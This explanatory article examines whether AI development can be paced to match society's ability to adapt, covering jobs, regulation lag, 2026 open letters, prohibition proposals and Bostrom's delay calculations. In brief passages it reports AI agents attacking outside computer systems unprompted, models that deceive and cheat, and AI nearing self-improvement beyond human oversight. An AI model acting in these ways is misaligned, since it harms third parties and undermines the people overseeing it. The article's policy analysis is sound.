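# Can AI development be kept to a pace society can adapt to? Jobs, human skill, social stability and survival

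## What is meant by the pace of AI and society's ability to adapt

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to need human thought, such as translating a contract, writing a computer program or answering a legal question. The strongest systems improve from month to month, but people take years to change occupation, schools take even longer to change what they teach, and a legislature may need several years to pass one law. Whether anyone can or should hold AI development to a pace that people and institutions can match depends on how these speeds compare.

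The question became pressing in 2026, partly because people who build AI began to ask it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, points out that four years ago AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code at the leading AI developers. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI could go from a toy to something like a country of geniuses in the time Congress can take to act. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

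### General AI, frontier AI and recursive self-improvement

Most older AI systems did one thing, such as playing chess or filtering spam. General AI means a system that can take on most kinds of intellectual work, such as law, chemistry and accounting, without being rebuilt for each. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a system that matches people across that whole range, though researchers disagree about where the threshold lies. Today's general-purpose systems are models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on vast amounts of data rather than from rules written by a programmer, as in older software. Frontier AI means the most capable of these systems at a given date, so a frontier model can be ordinary a year later.

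Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do further research. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the cost of running a model at a fixed level of ability was falling about tenfold a year, while the computing hardware available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI workers of the same ability each year, whereas human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. While AI contributes only a small share of the world's research, its 25-fold growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI contributes as much as humans do, it accounts for almost all further growth, and the total rises steeply. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress would probably fit into less than ten years.

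That forecast makes the large assumption that current trends will continue up to and past the point where AI research matches human research. It also has fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, speeding up less than mathematics or computer science. Still, AI companies no longer see the assumption as remote. Anthropic warned in June 2026 that AI systems were nearing the point where they could improve themselves without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026).

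### Three rates, and what happened to translators

"The pace of AI" can refer to three things. Capability pace is how fast the most advanced systems become able to do more. One common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. Adoption, which some authors call diffusion, is the spread of AI into use by firms, public bodies and people. Adjustment is how workers and institutions adapt, such as by moving jobs, retraining or rewriting rules. Much public argument confuses the three, for instance by treating a high test score as proof that workers are losing their jobs.

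Translation shows that AI can improve much faster than it affects jobs. Google launched its translation service in 2006, and around 2016 neural machine translation, which learns from large numbers of translated examples, brought a marked improvement. Eight years later, Michigan Public (2024) reported that the predicted mass loss of translators' jobs had not happened.

From 2010 anyone in the United States could use Google Translate as an app, but adoption was much higher in some places than in others. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets and found that translator employment did worse where people used the tool more. The result held up under an instrumental variable test, a statistical method for separating cause from coincidence. Frey estimates that employers would otherwise have created about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023.

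The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that studies economic policy, seems to report the opposite. It found that US employment of language professionals almost tripled over 20 years, and that machine translation did not replace their work between 2015 and 2019. Both accounts can be true, because an occupation can grow and still grow less than it would have without machine translation. Part of the adjustment, then, came from people who never became translators, and who are not counted as laid off. Those who stayed did more post-editing (correcting a machine's draft), and the OECD notes fears that this would lower their pay.

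Later figures are worse. Translators' share of US employment is now almost 20% below its peak, after falling markedly in the last five years, and their pay has been slipping relative to other workers' since about 2010, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. In 2019, job counts still showed little sign of harm, although pay had shown it almost from the start. Translation is a limited guide to the effects of general AI, because there are few translators and most of the jobs they might move to were not under the same pressure at the same time.

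### What would count as keeping up

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast that developers may have to pace AI to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic, in arguing for the option of a slowdown, refers to time for "societal structures", as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026). Neither phrase specifies what a society that had kept up would look like, and there are at least three possible answers, which do not agree.

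One is an employment standard, which requires that the change bring no lasting rise in joblessness. A society meets it as long as displacement stays within its adjustment capacity. Displacement is the loss of work, or of openings for new workers, because a machine does the task. Adjustment capacity is the number of people or cases a society's retraining, hiring, support and rule-making systems can handle in a given time. The standard is attractive because statistics offices already collect the figures, but it misses a lot. American translators met it for most of the past two decades even though their pay fell.

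Under a rules standard, society keeps pace if its institutions can revise their rules before harm takes hold. Amodei's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability upset the cybersecurity world in 2026. He worries that the early policy responses are at least a year behind the technology. Unemployment statistics would not show this kind of failure.

The third is a steering standard, under which people must still be able to understand the change well enough to direct it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a thought experiment in which all the technological change from 1925 to 2025 still happens, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The effect is the same as if technology advanced ten times faster. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed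 that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have led to a different and much riskier course.

If AI took over a quarter of a country's office work in two years, while voters and parliament stayed in charge and paid the displaced workers well, the country would fail the employment standard but might pass the steering one. If everybody instead kept a job, but the job was to sign off decisions by machines that no one could follow, there would be no unemployment, but nobody would be steering. The choice of standard also affects which rate matters. Jobs go when employers put AI to use, so people concerned about employment have reason to look first at the pace of adoption, while those concerned about steering have more direct reason to look at the pace of capabilities.

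### Older accounts of the gap

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn argued that the parts of a modern culture change at unequal rates. Tools, factories and materials usually change first, and the customs, laws and forms of government that people use to live with them change later. Ogburn called this delay cultural lag. For example, American settlers cut timber as though it would never run out, and Ogburn estimated that the country turned to conservation at least 25 years late.

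Industrial accidents are a grimmer example. They killed around 25,000 American workers in 1913, and before the states passed compensation laws, an injured worker often had to sue the employer and wait a year or more for the money. Germany had a compensation scheme by 1884, so the idea was already available to Americans. Ogburn blamed the delay on state legislatures, most of which met only every two years, and on the need for the whole society to agree on a remedy for injuries that one class suffered.

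Ogburn's theory of cultural lag has since been criticized. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, finds it "neither scientifically nor theoretically sound", citing a selective choice of cases among other faults. The history *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* argues that the theory lasted because it let social scientists take sides while looking impartial. Ogburn had already conceded that people often disagree about whether an institution is badly adapted, and that any old law looks outdated once somebody has thought of a better one. The same objection applies to AI, since saying that society is lagging means little unless the speaker says by which standard.

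In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, tried to explain why acting early is so hard. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that while a technology is young and easy to change, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are clear, other things depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. His example was the motor car, which engineers could have altered easily in 1908, when nobody could foresee the smog. He therefore advised choosing decisions that are easy to reverse and keeping several options open.

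Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects to that advice because reversibility costs money, and a developer who cannot predict the harm cannot tell how much reversibility is worth paying for. Croy thinks that foresight comes in degrees, and that slow development makes sense once experience has made the dangers predictable.

Late regulation has sometimes worked better than the starkest form of Collingridge's dilemma would suggest. The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* recounts how rich countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before regulation caught up and made cars cleaner. But the article counts this as success only where the delay causes no sudden environmental collapse or irreversible loss. It lists risks from diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among those that have proved hardest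 to manage, and general AI fits that description well. Amodei also invokes Collingridge to explain why Anthropic at first backed only disclosure rules, because he thinks a stricter law written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. He now thinks those dangers are clear enough for binding regulation.

Lawyers call the gap between technology and the law the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that technology keeps accelerating while legislation, regulation and the courts are, if anything, slowing down. As a result, some activities fall under obsolete rules and others have no meaningful oversight. The introduction to Marchant, Allenby and Herkert's *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011) gives data privacy as an example. Regulators write rules for the technology as it exists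 at one moment, and practices have changed by the time the rules apply. The term is easily confused with pacing, which in the AI debate means deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI improves, without halting it.

Marchant proposes new legal tools to address the gap, and Ogburn proposed making the adjustment as quick as possible. Both try to speed up society's adaptation. People who want to pace AI propose slowing the technology down as well.

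### The argument in steps

Their reasoning, in the form that links jobs to human survival, runs as follows.

1. AI replaces intellectual labour quickly, in many occupations at once.
2. Workers, schools, laws and political institutions cannot adjust in the time available.
3. As a result jobs disappear, human skills decay and social order weakens.
4. This erosion raises survival risk, the chance that AI leads to human extinction or to a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.
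5. Governments and companies should therefore monitor the pace of AI and govern it.

The opening claim concerns adoption as much as capability, because a model can replace workers only if it is used. The claim about adjustment can be true when judged by rules and false when judged by employment, even in the same country and year. The claim about erosion covers jobs, skills and social order, and any of these could hold up while another declines. The step from erosion to survival risk is the largest, because societies have recovered from mass unemployment and unrest before.

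People can also accept or reject the conclusion separately from the premises. Someone who thinks the labour market will cope may still want to govern the pace of AI because they fear that recursive self-improvement will outpace human control while most people still have their jobs. Someone who accepts every premise may still reject the conclusion because they think that a slowdown would not hold, that it would do more harm than it prevented, or that governments would do more good by spending the money on helping people adjust.

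## The case for slowing or stopping AI development

People who want slower AI development disagree about how much slower it should be. Some favour pacing, which would let frontier AI keep improving, but more slowly. Others want governments to forbid the most powerful systems until there is good reason to think them safe. Both groups want to buy time, mostly to learn how to control AI. Giving workers, schools and legislatures time to adjust is a separate reason, and it might require a pause of a different length.

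### "Pacing the Frontier"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI developers for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Elon Musk signed it. The pause never happened, and today's systems are substantially more powerful than the original GPT-4, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*.

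"Pacing the Frontier", the letter from AI company employees that appeared on 28 July 2026, is more cautious. Mowshowitz reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers reason that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time". But no company or country wants to slow down alone while its competitors continue, and nobody yet has the means to slow everyone at once. The signers therefore want the US government to back an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier".

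They want a way to slow AI development but do not ask anyone to use it yet. According to experts cited by Nolan, the companies hope for neutral, government-backed rules that could be used to verify that a slowdown was happening. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the many signers he had spoken to do not want a pause.

The list had grown to 1,324 names when Willison (2026) wrote about it on 2 August. It includes Amodei and four of his Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. In a first-day count that Mowshowitz quotes, only 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people, so the low percentages may reflect whom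 they approached more than what other employees believe.

The signers also disagree with one another in their published comments, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he considers a plan better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, however, can imagine an urgent need for an indefinite ban.

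Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thinks the letter is much too vague. His group expects lethal results from superintelligence, which means AI that surpasses people at essentially every intellectual task. He argues that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed this much about whether it would collapse. He also doubts that security measures or oversight could contain machines that improve themselves. Mowshowitz would also have gone further, but he defends the wording because he thinks the letter says about as much as it could while still attracting so many senior signatories.

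### What changed Amodei's mind

Six months before the letter, one of its most prominent signers called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, he wrote, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody has a way to make them stop. He thought a "slight moderation" was possible if the democracies denied their rivals advanced chips and used the resulting lead to build AI more carefully. He added that more drastic action might be justified one day, but only on stronger evidence of imminent danger than existed then.

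By September he thought he had such evidence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for the change. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems that same summer without being asked to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar flaws could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

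He also argues that researchers could make better use of a pause now than in 2023. He thinks a pause made little sense then, because models could not act coherently in the world, or deceive and cheat to any significant degree. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers intend.

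A commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes changed his mind for a related reason. He writes that pausing for a year at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, would have changed nothing, but that AI agents have now sped up the best safety researchers so much that six more months might decide the outcome. But the same agents also speed up the work that makes models more powerful, so extra months help only if the companies move effort from that work to safety research. Amodei does insist that they must use the time wisely.

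Amodei has changed his estimate of the danger and his view of what extra time is good for, but his view of what rivals would do has changed much less. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, still describes stopping or pausing as "both infeasible and undesirable", and he has not withdrawn the January argument about authoritarian countries. He now hopes to coordinate with them as far as possible while keeping the export controls on chips, and he says that the United States can pace development without losing its lead. This is close to the January idea of using a lead to allow time for caution. Unless coordination with China works, the delay he can defend is therefore about as long as the American lead.

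In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely. But he notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself.

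### Support from OpenAI's chief scientist and an economics columnist

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) a week before Amodei's September essay. In it, he recalls a night in 2023 when he and a colleague saw early results from a new training method and stayed at the office, trying to take in that machines meaningfully smarter than themselves would arrive in their lifetime. He now believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", a line Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

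Pachocki also responds to what he considers the strongest argument for speed, in a passage that Willison reproduces. The argument is that dangerous AI will exist somewhere, so defenders will need powerful AI of their own to protect infrastructure and stop rogue agents. He accepts this need and makes it a priority for OpenAI, but says it must not become "an excuse for recklessness". This leaves open how to tell necessary speed from reckless speed. Part of his answer seems to be formal safety standards that a model must meet before developers go further. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, also called *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI would hold back alone if it had to, but enforcing wider commitments would require international coordination.

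Axios quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, and that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%.

Some people who don't run AI companies reached similar conclusions. In June, Martin Wolf, chief economics commentator of the Financial Times, called for a "technological disarmament pact" between the United States and China in *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026), saying it would make everyone feel more secure. A September column in The Irish Times, *'I told you so' will be too late* (2026), backs a slowdown as the right decision, though a practically and politically difficult one. Its title refers to the usual reason for acting before the evidence is complete, which is that nobody gains from being proved right after an irreversible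 disaster.

The state legislators who led the passage of three AI safety laws also told the companies in a September letter (New York State Assembly, 2026) that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe.

### Stopping instead of slowing

The Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement goes much further. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right. In the institute's own polling, 64% of respondents agreed with the demand and 5% preferred the status quo.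 Those figures deserve some caution because they come from an advocate and few people have thought about the subject.

Pacing and prohibition put the burden of proof in different places. Pacing lets developers continue, more slowly, while outside evaluators check whether each model is safe. The statement would ban building superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be done safely, and the ban has no end date. This is a stricter safeguard, but scientists may never be able to meet its condition, because they would have to agree about a kind of system that nobody had been allowed to build. Amodei's remark about bacteria applies here too, unless scientists can learn enough about stronger models by studying weaker ones.

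Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the institute, had set out a fuller argument earlier in 2025, in the essay *Keep the Future Human*. He wants to prevent only the development of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A system with all three can do a scientist's job, whereas a program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but narrow, so it remains a tool for scientists to use. Aguirre wants developers to build powerful tools instead, which would keep many of the medical and scientific benefits that people cite against a ban. However, developers may already be very close to building the systems he wants to prevent. Pachocki describes current models as able to operate computers, work with people and with each other, and carry out research projects.

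A Chinese version of the argument appeared in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng's main concern is how developers now teach models human values, which is largely by having people judge the models' answers and training the models towards the answers people prefer. He expects this to fail with superintelligence, many of whose thoughts people could not understand, and thinks any small error in its goals could grow into a catastrophe. The newspaper presents the interview as a response to the October statement, but Zeng's own recommendation is milder and sounds closer to Pachocki's position than to a prohibitionist's. He says it is better "to slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety.

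Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, wants AI development to stop completely, and he thinks that people who propose pacing it misunderstand the danger. He compares the situation to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that you can barely see your own hands, with no idea where the edge is. Amodei, he says, proposes slowing to about 50 km/h, but "You need to stop the car!" In December 2026, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) decided that he had been too generous and changed the 50 to 85. He was responding to Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Over six generations of models, he calculates, these waits would add 84 days of life.

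In this comparison, whether slowing down is enough depends on how far the driver can see. A car is safe at any speed from which it can stop within the visible distance, so in very thick fog 50 km/h is far too fast, but a walking pace might be safe. Amodei believes that studying today's models makes the dangers ahead easier to see, while Häggström believes that catastrophe could come with no warning at all. If Häggström is right, slowing down mostly postpones the catastrophe, and he accepts that a company on course to destroy the world should stop at once, whatever its competitors do. Amodei replies, in effect, that the other companies would continue.

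### Time to control AI and time to adjust

The call to "buy time" has two purposes. Researchers could use the time to make AI controllable by aligning models, testing them and catching the ones that misbehave. This work requires specialists with access to the most advanced models. Workers and institutions could use the time to adjust. Millions of people would need to retrain, schools would need to change what they teach, and legislatures would need to rewrite tax and benefit rules, but hardly any of them would need inside access to an AI company.

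| Text | Time to control AI | Time to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Shared safety rules for advanced systems | Asks whether to automate all jobs; wants institutions that can cope with economic and political disruption |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Almost the whole argument | Society "may need" time too, but jobs do not come up |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Both of the events that changed his mind | Lists economic disruption as a risk; briefly welcomes more time for public debate |
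| Pachocki | Alignment and monitoring are his test for continuing | A general warning that nobody is prepared |
| Superintelligence statement | The first condition for lifting the ban | A preamble mentions human economic obsolescence; the public must consent |
| Aguirre | A central reason | Also central, since he objects to AI that replaces people |
| Häggström | The whole argument | Absent |
| Zeng, in China Daily | The whole argument | Absent |

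The texts of 2026, then, give less weight to adjustment than the letter of 2023 did. Some company statements are exceptions. Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" partly "so society can prepare", and Altman's remark about giving society time to harden was at least partly about adjustment. More than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates put the economy first in a July 2026 statement, but they asked for faster adjustment and left the speed of AI to others. They called on governments and businesses to prepare at once for a change that could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and much faster. CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) describes this as a demand for preparation.

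### Whether one pause could serve both purposes

In January 2026, Amodei thought that AI better than people at nearly everything could be one or two years away, and that many of its effects on society might take a few years longer. If "a few" means two or three, and a slowdown adds his extra year or two, the full effects would arrive roughly four to seven years from then. That is long enough to reform unemployment benefits or put a group of workers through a new degree, but short compared with past adjustments. American states took decades to follow Germany's example on compensation for injured workers, and the effect of better machine translation on translators' jobs took years to become clear.

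Slowing frontier development would not delay the early job losses either. Amodei expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and models already on sale could cause many of those losses. Employers could keep installing these models during a slowdown, and the slowdown might even speed up adoption. Mowshowitz expects that if AI companies moved some effort from raw capability to safety, they would sell more AI and more people would use it. A slowdown would still spare workers the shock of models that do not yet exist.

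The two purposes also call for ending a pause at different times. A pause for the sake of control should end once researchers know how to make the next models safe. But employers will trust a well-aligned system with more work than an unreliable one, so success at control could bring on the job losses that workers needed time to prepare for. The superintelligence ban could last far longer, but it covers only systems beyond human ability, and a model can do most of an accounts department's work without being superintelligent. Only the ban's requirement of public consent lets voters who fear for their jobs keep it in place after scientists are satisfied about safety.

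Amodei's case against the 2023 pause seems weaker when the aim is to give society time to adapt. Perhaps alignment researchers could have learned little from that year's models, but labour ministries and schools did not need a frontier model to begin work on retraining or income support, so three more years would have been of some use to them. They would still have faced Collingridge's problem. In 2023 nobody could say with much confidence which occupations AI would affect first, so a government might have spent the time retraining people for the wrong ones.

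## The case against slowing AI development

People who oppose a slowdown also disagree with one another. Some expect AI to change the economy gradually enough for society to adjust without a slowdown. Others expect benefits so large and so close that any delay would lead to avoidable deaths. Mowshowitz lists both among the basic objections to a pause in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. The two are in tension, because people lose less by waiting if AI is about to change less. A separate objection is that a slowdown would mainly help the leading companies or China.

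### Speed limits between the laboratory and the workplace

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will bring gradual change. By "normal" they mean that AI, like electricity and the internet, is an important technology that people can keep under control. They also mean that its large economic effects will take decades, because every stage between the laboratory and the workplace limits how fast it can spread.

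Invention, in their terms, is the development of new methods, such as the large language models behind today's chatbots. It can move fast, but test scores exaggerate its speed. The commentary *Lab vs. Life* explains that this happens because tasks that are easier to score tend to be less like the complex work professionals do. A bar exam, for example, is easy to mark, but answering exam questions is not a lawyer's daily work.

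Innovation turns a method into a product. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan describes a "big gap between models and products", and much of that gap is a lack of reliability. A system that gets a task right nine times out of ten makes an impressive demonstration, but a car that stops at only nine red lights out of ten is too dangerous to use. Self-driving cars performed well in tests many years before ordinary passengers could ride in them.

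Adoption starts when people and firms decide to use the product. In 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slowest part comes later, when organisations reorganise around the technology. Factory owners at first put electric motors where the steam engine had stood. The big gains came about four decades after the first power stations, once owners had redesigned their factories around many small motors.

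### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have not changed their minds as models have become much stronger, partly because their argument never relied on models staying weak. After the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 won them new readers, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* said that anyone persuaded by the launch may have misunderstood their thesis.

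Narayanan's main evidence from 2026 is software engineering. He notes that companies still need engineers, even though AI now writes nearly all the code at many of them. A year earlier, people expected this to make engineers obsolete. Teams release software moderately faster, and it remains unclear how much users have gained. He expects a similar pattern in other office work, with AI doing the tasks that can be specified and people doing the essential work in between, which is hard to formalise.

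In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July conference talk, he says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. But he thinks people stay in control partly because AI research still needs them at many points, and that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors unaided, could end that control. He thinks regulating such a loop would be better than limiting computing power. Amodei's plan for pacing AI development also targets AI that improves AI.

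By November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were writing in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time to shape technology's impacts". They object to preserving the status quo as a goal in itself, and cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. They would put most of the effort into reforming institutions. For instance, if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials become the bottleneck, and somebody should work out how to speed them up.

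In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) are wary of drastic intervention. They point out that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. This effort worked as well as it did because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. The techniques for building AI, by contrast, are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan think rival states can catch up within months. They prefer resilience, meaning many separate defences across society, so that safety does not depend on preventing everyone from obtaining a capability.

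### Why AI might spread faster than electricity did

A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild the factory, whereas an office can start using a new AI model on the computers it already has. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay, cites a finding that generative AI spread faster than the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to that comparison because a personal computer cost far more and because a count of users doesn't show how little many of them use AI. The point about usage is fair, although the figures are now two years old. The point about cost seems to help their critics, because low cost is one reason to expect software to spread quickly.

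A more serious problem is that some dangers do not depend on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker can cause harm without going through the slow process of organisational change. Derek Thompson, the journalist whose essay *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) they were answering, accepts their account of jobs, since unemployment was still low, but thinks the risks from hacking and biological weapons justify extraordinary measures. AI companies can also use a new model in their own research as soon as they have it, so the usual delays in adoption offer little protection against recursive self-improvement.

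Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt predictions of sudden mass unemployment, and the history of machine translation supports that doubt. It gives less reassurance about control, and it doesn't show that people would manage to direct even a slow change. *AI is Not Normal Technology* makes the related point that a gradual transformation can still be unlike any earlier one.

### What a delay costs

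Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose 2014 book on superintelligence made its dangers widely known, gives the most detailed argument about the harm of waiting. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and slow the ageing that kill most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could die from an operation but is also in danger without it.

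He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that success would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

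which is true for any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Few supporters of pacing want to wait for ever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Leaving aside the small value of the extra year itself, waiting one more year pays when

fall in the chance of catastrophe > share of people who die that year × chance that a launch now would succeed.

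The left side is the reduction in risk, and the right side is the postponed benefit, which comes too late for people who die in the meantime. Including income would add to the right side the year of higher living standards that everyone else misses.

If a launch carries a 20% risk of death and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it to 18%, a gain of 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, based on Bostrom's figure of 40 years of remaining life. They would have had an 80% chance of surviving a launch and living very long lives, so the loss is 2.5% × 80%, which is also 2 points. In this example, waiting a year makes almost no difference.

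Bostrom's full formula for the best delay, t*, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the initial risk, m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a success (1/1,400), r is the rate of safety progress (about 0.105 when the risk falls by 10% a year), and ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best choice is to launch at once. In the example it is slightly more than 1, so the formula gives a wait of 8.1 months, after which the risk of killing everyone is still 18.6%.

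Bostrom calculates the best delay for many other combinations, some of which appear here.

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 80% initial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

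### When Bostrom's calculation favours delay

In this calculation, a long wait makes sense when the risk is high and researchers reduce it steadily but not very fast. If they hardly reduce it, people die during the wait for little gain in safety, and if they reduce it quickly, a short wait is enough. Caring less about the distant future also favours waiting, because the centuries of extra life then count for less. With a discount of 3% a year, the best wait in the 20% example grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. But if life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, perhaps partly because of higher incomes, it is best to launch immediately.

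With better medicine, people would lose much less by waiting for superintelligence. Bostrom says it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that ordinary research would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years, because most people could then expect to live that long. But the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight favors a shorter wait.

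The timing of a pause matters as much as its length. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because researchers can then study the system itself. In one set of his calculations, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. He concludes that the best pause at that stage is usually between a few months and a few years, and that it is often worth hurrying to reach that stage. Amodei also thinks researchers learn more from more capable models, but he wants to slow down before those models arrive.

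Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might conclude it had been pointless and refuse a later one they needed. A national security exemption could shift the work to the military. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. A temporary pause could turn into a permanent ban. He says his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

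### How much a short delay really costs

The formula supports haste less strongly than it appears to. According to Bostrom's equations, waiting five years instead of 8.1 months in the 20% example would reduce average expected life by roughly 2%, from about 1,121 years to 1,094, and lower the chance of extinction to 12%. Someone who considers only their own lifespan would slightly prefer the shorter wait, but anyone who also cares whether there are future generations would probably choose the longer one.

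Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of his analysis. He notes that even very long delays can be right if they make human extinction less likely, and in a discussion of the paper he said he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. In an earlier calculation, *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Damon Binder found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that it would be rational for selfish actors to accept more. This is a reason to be cautious about letting a handful of executives decide when to deploy AGI.

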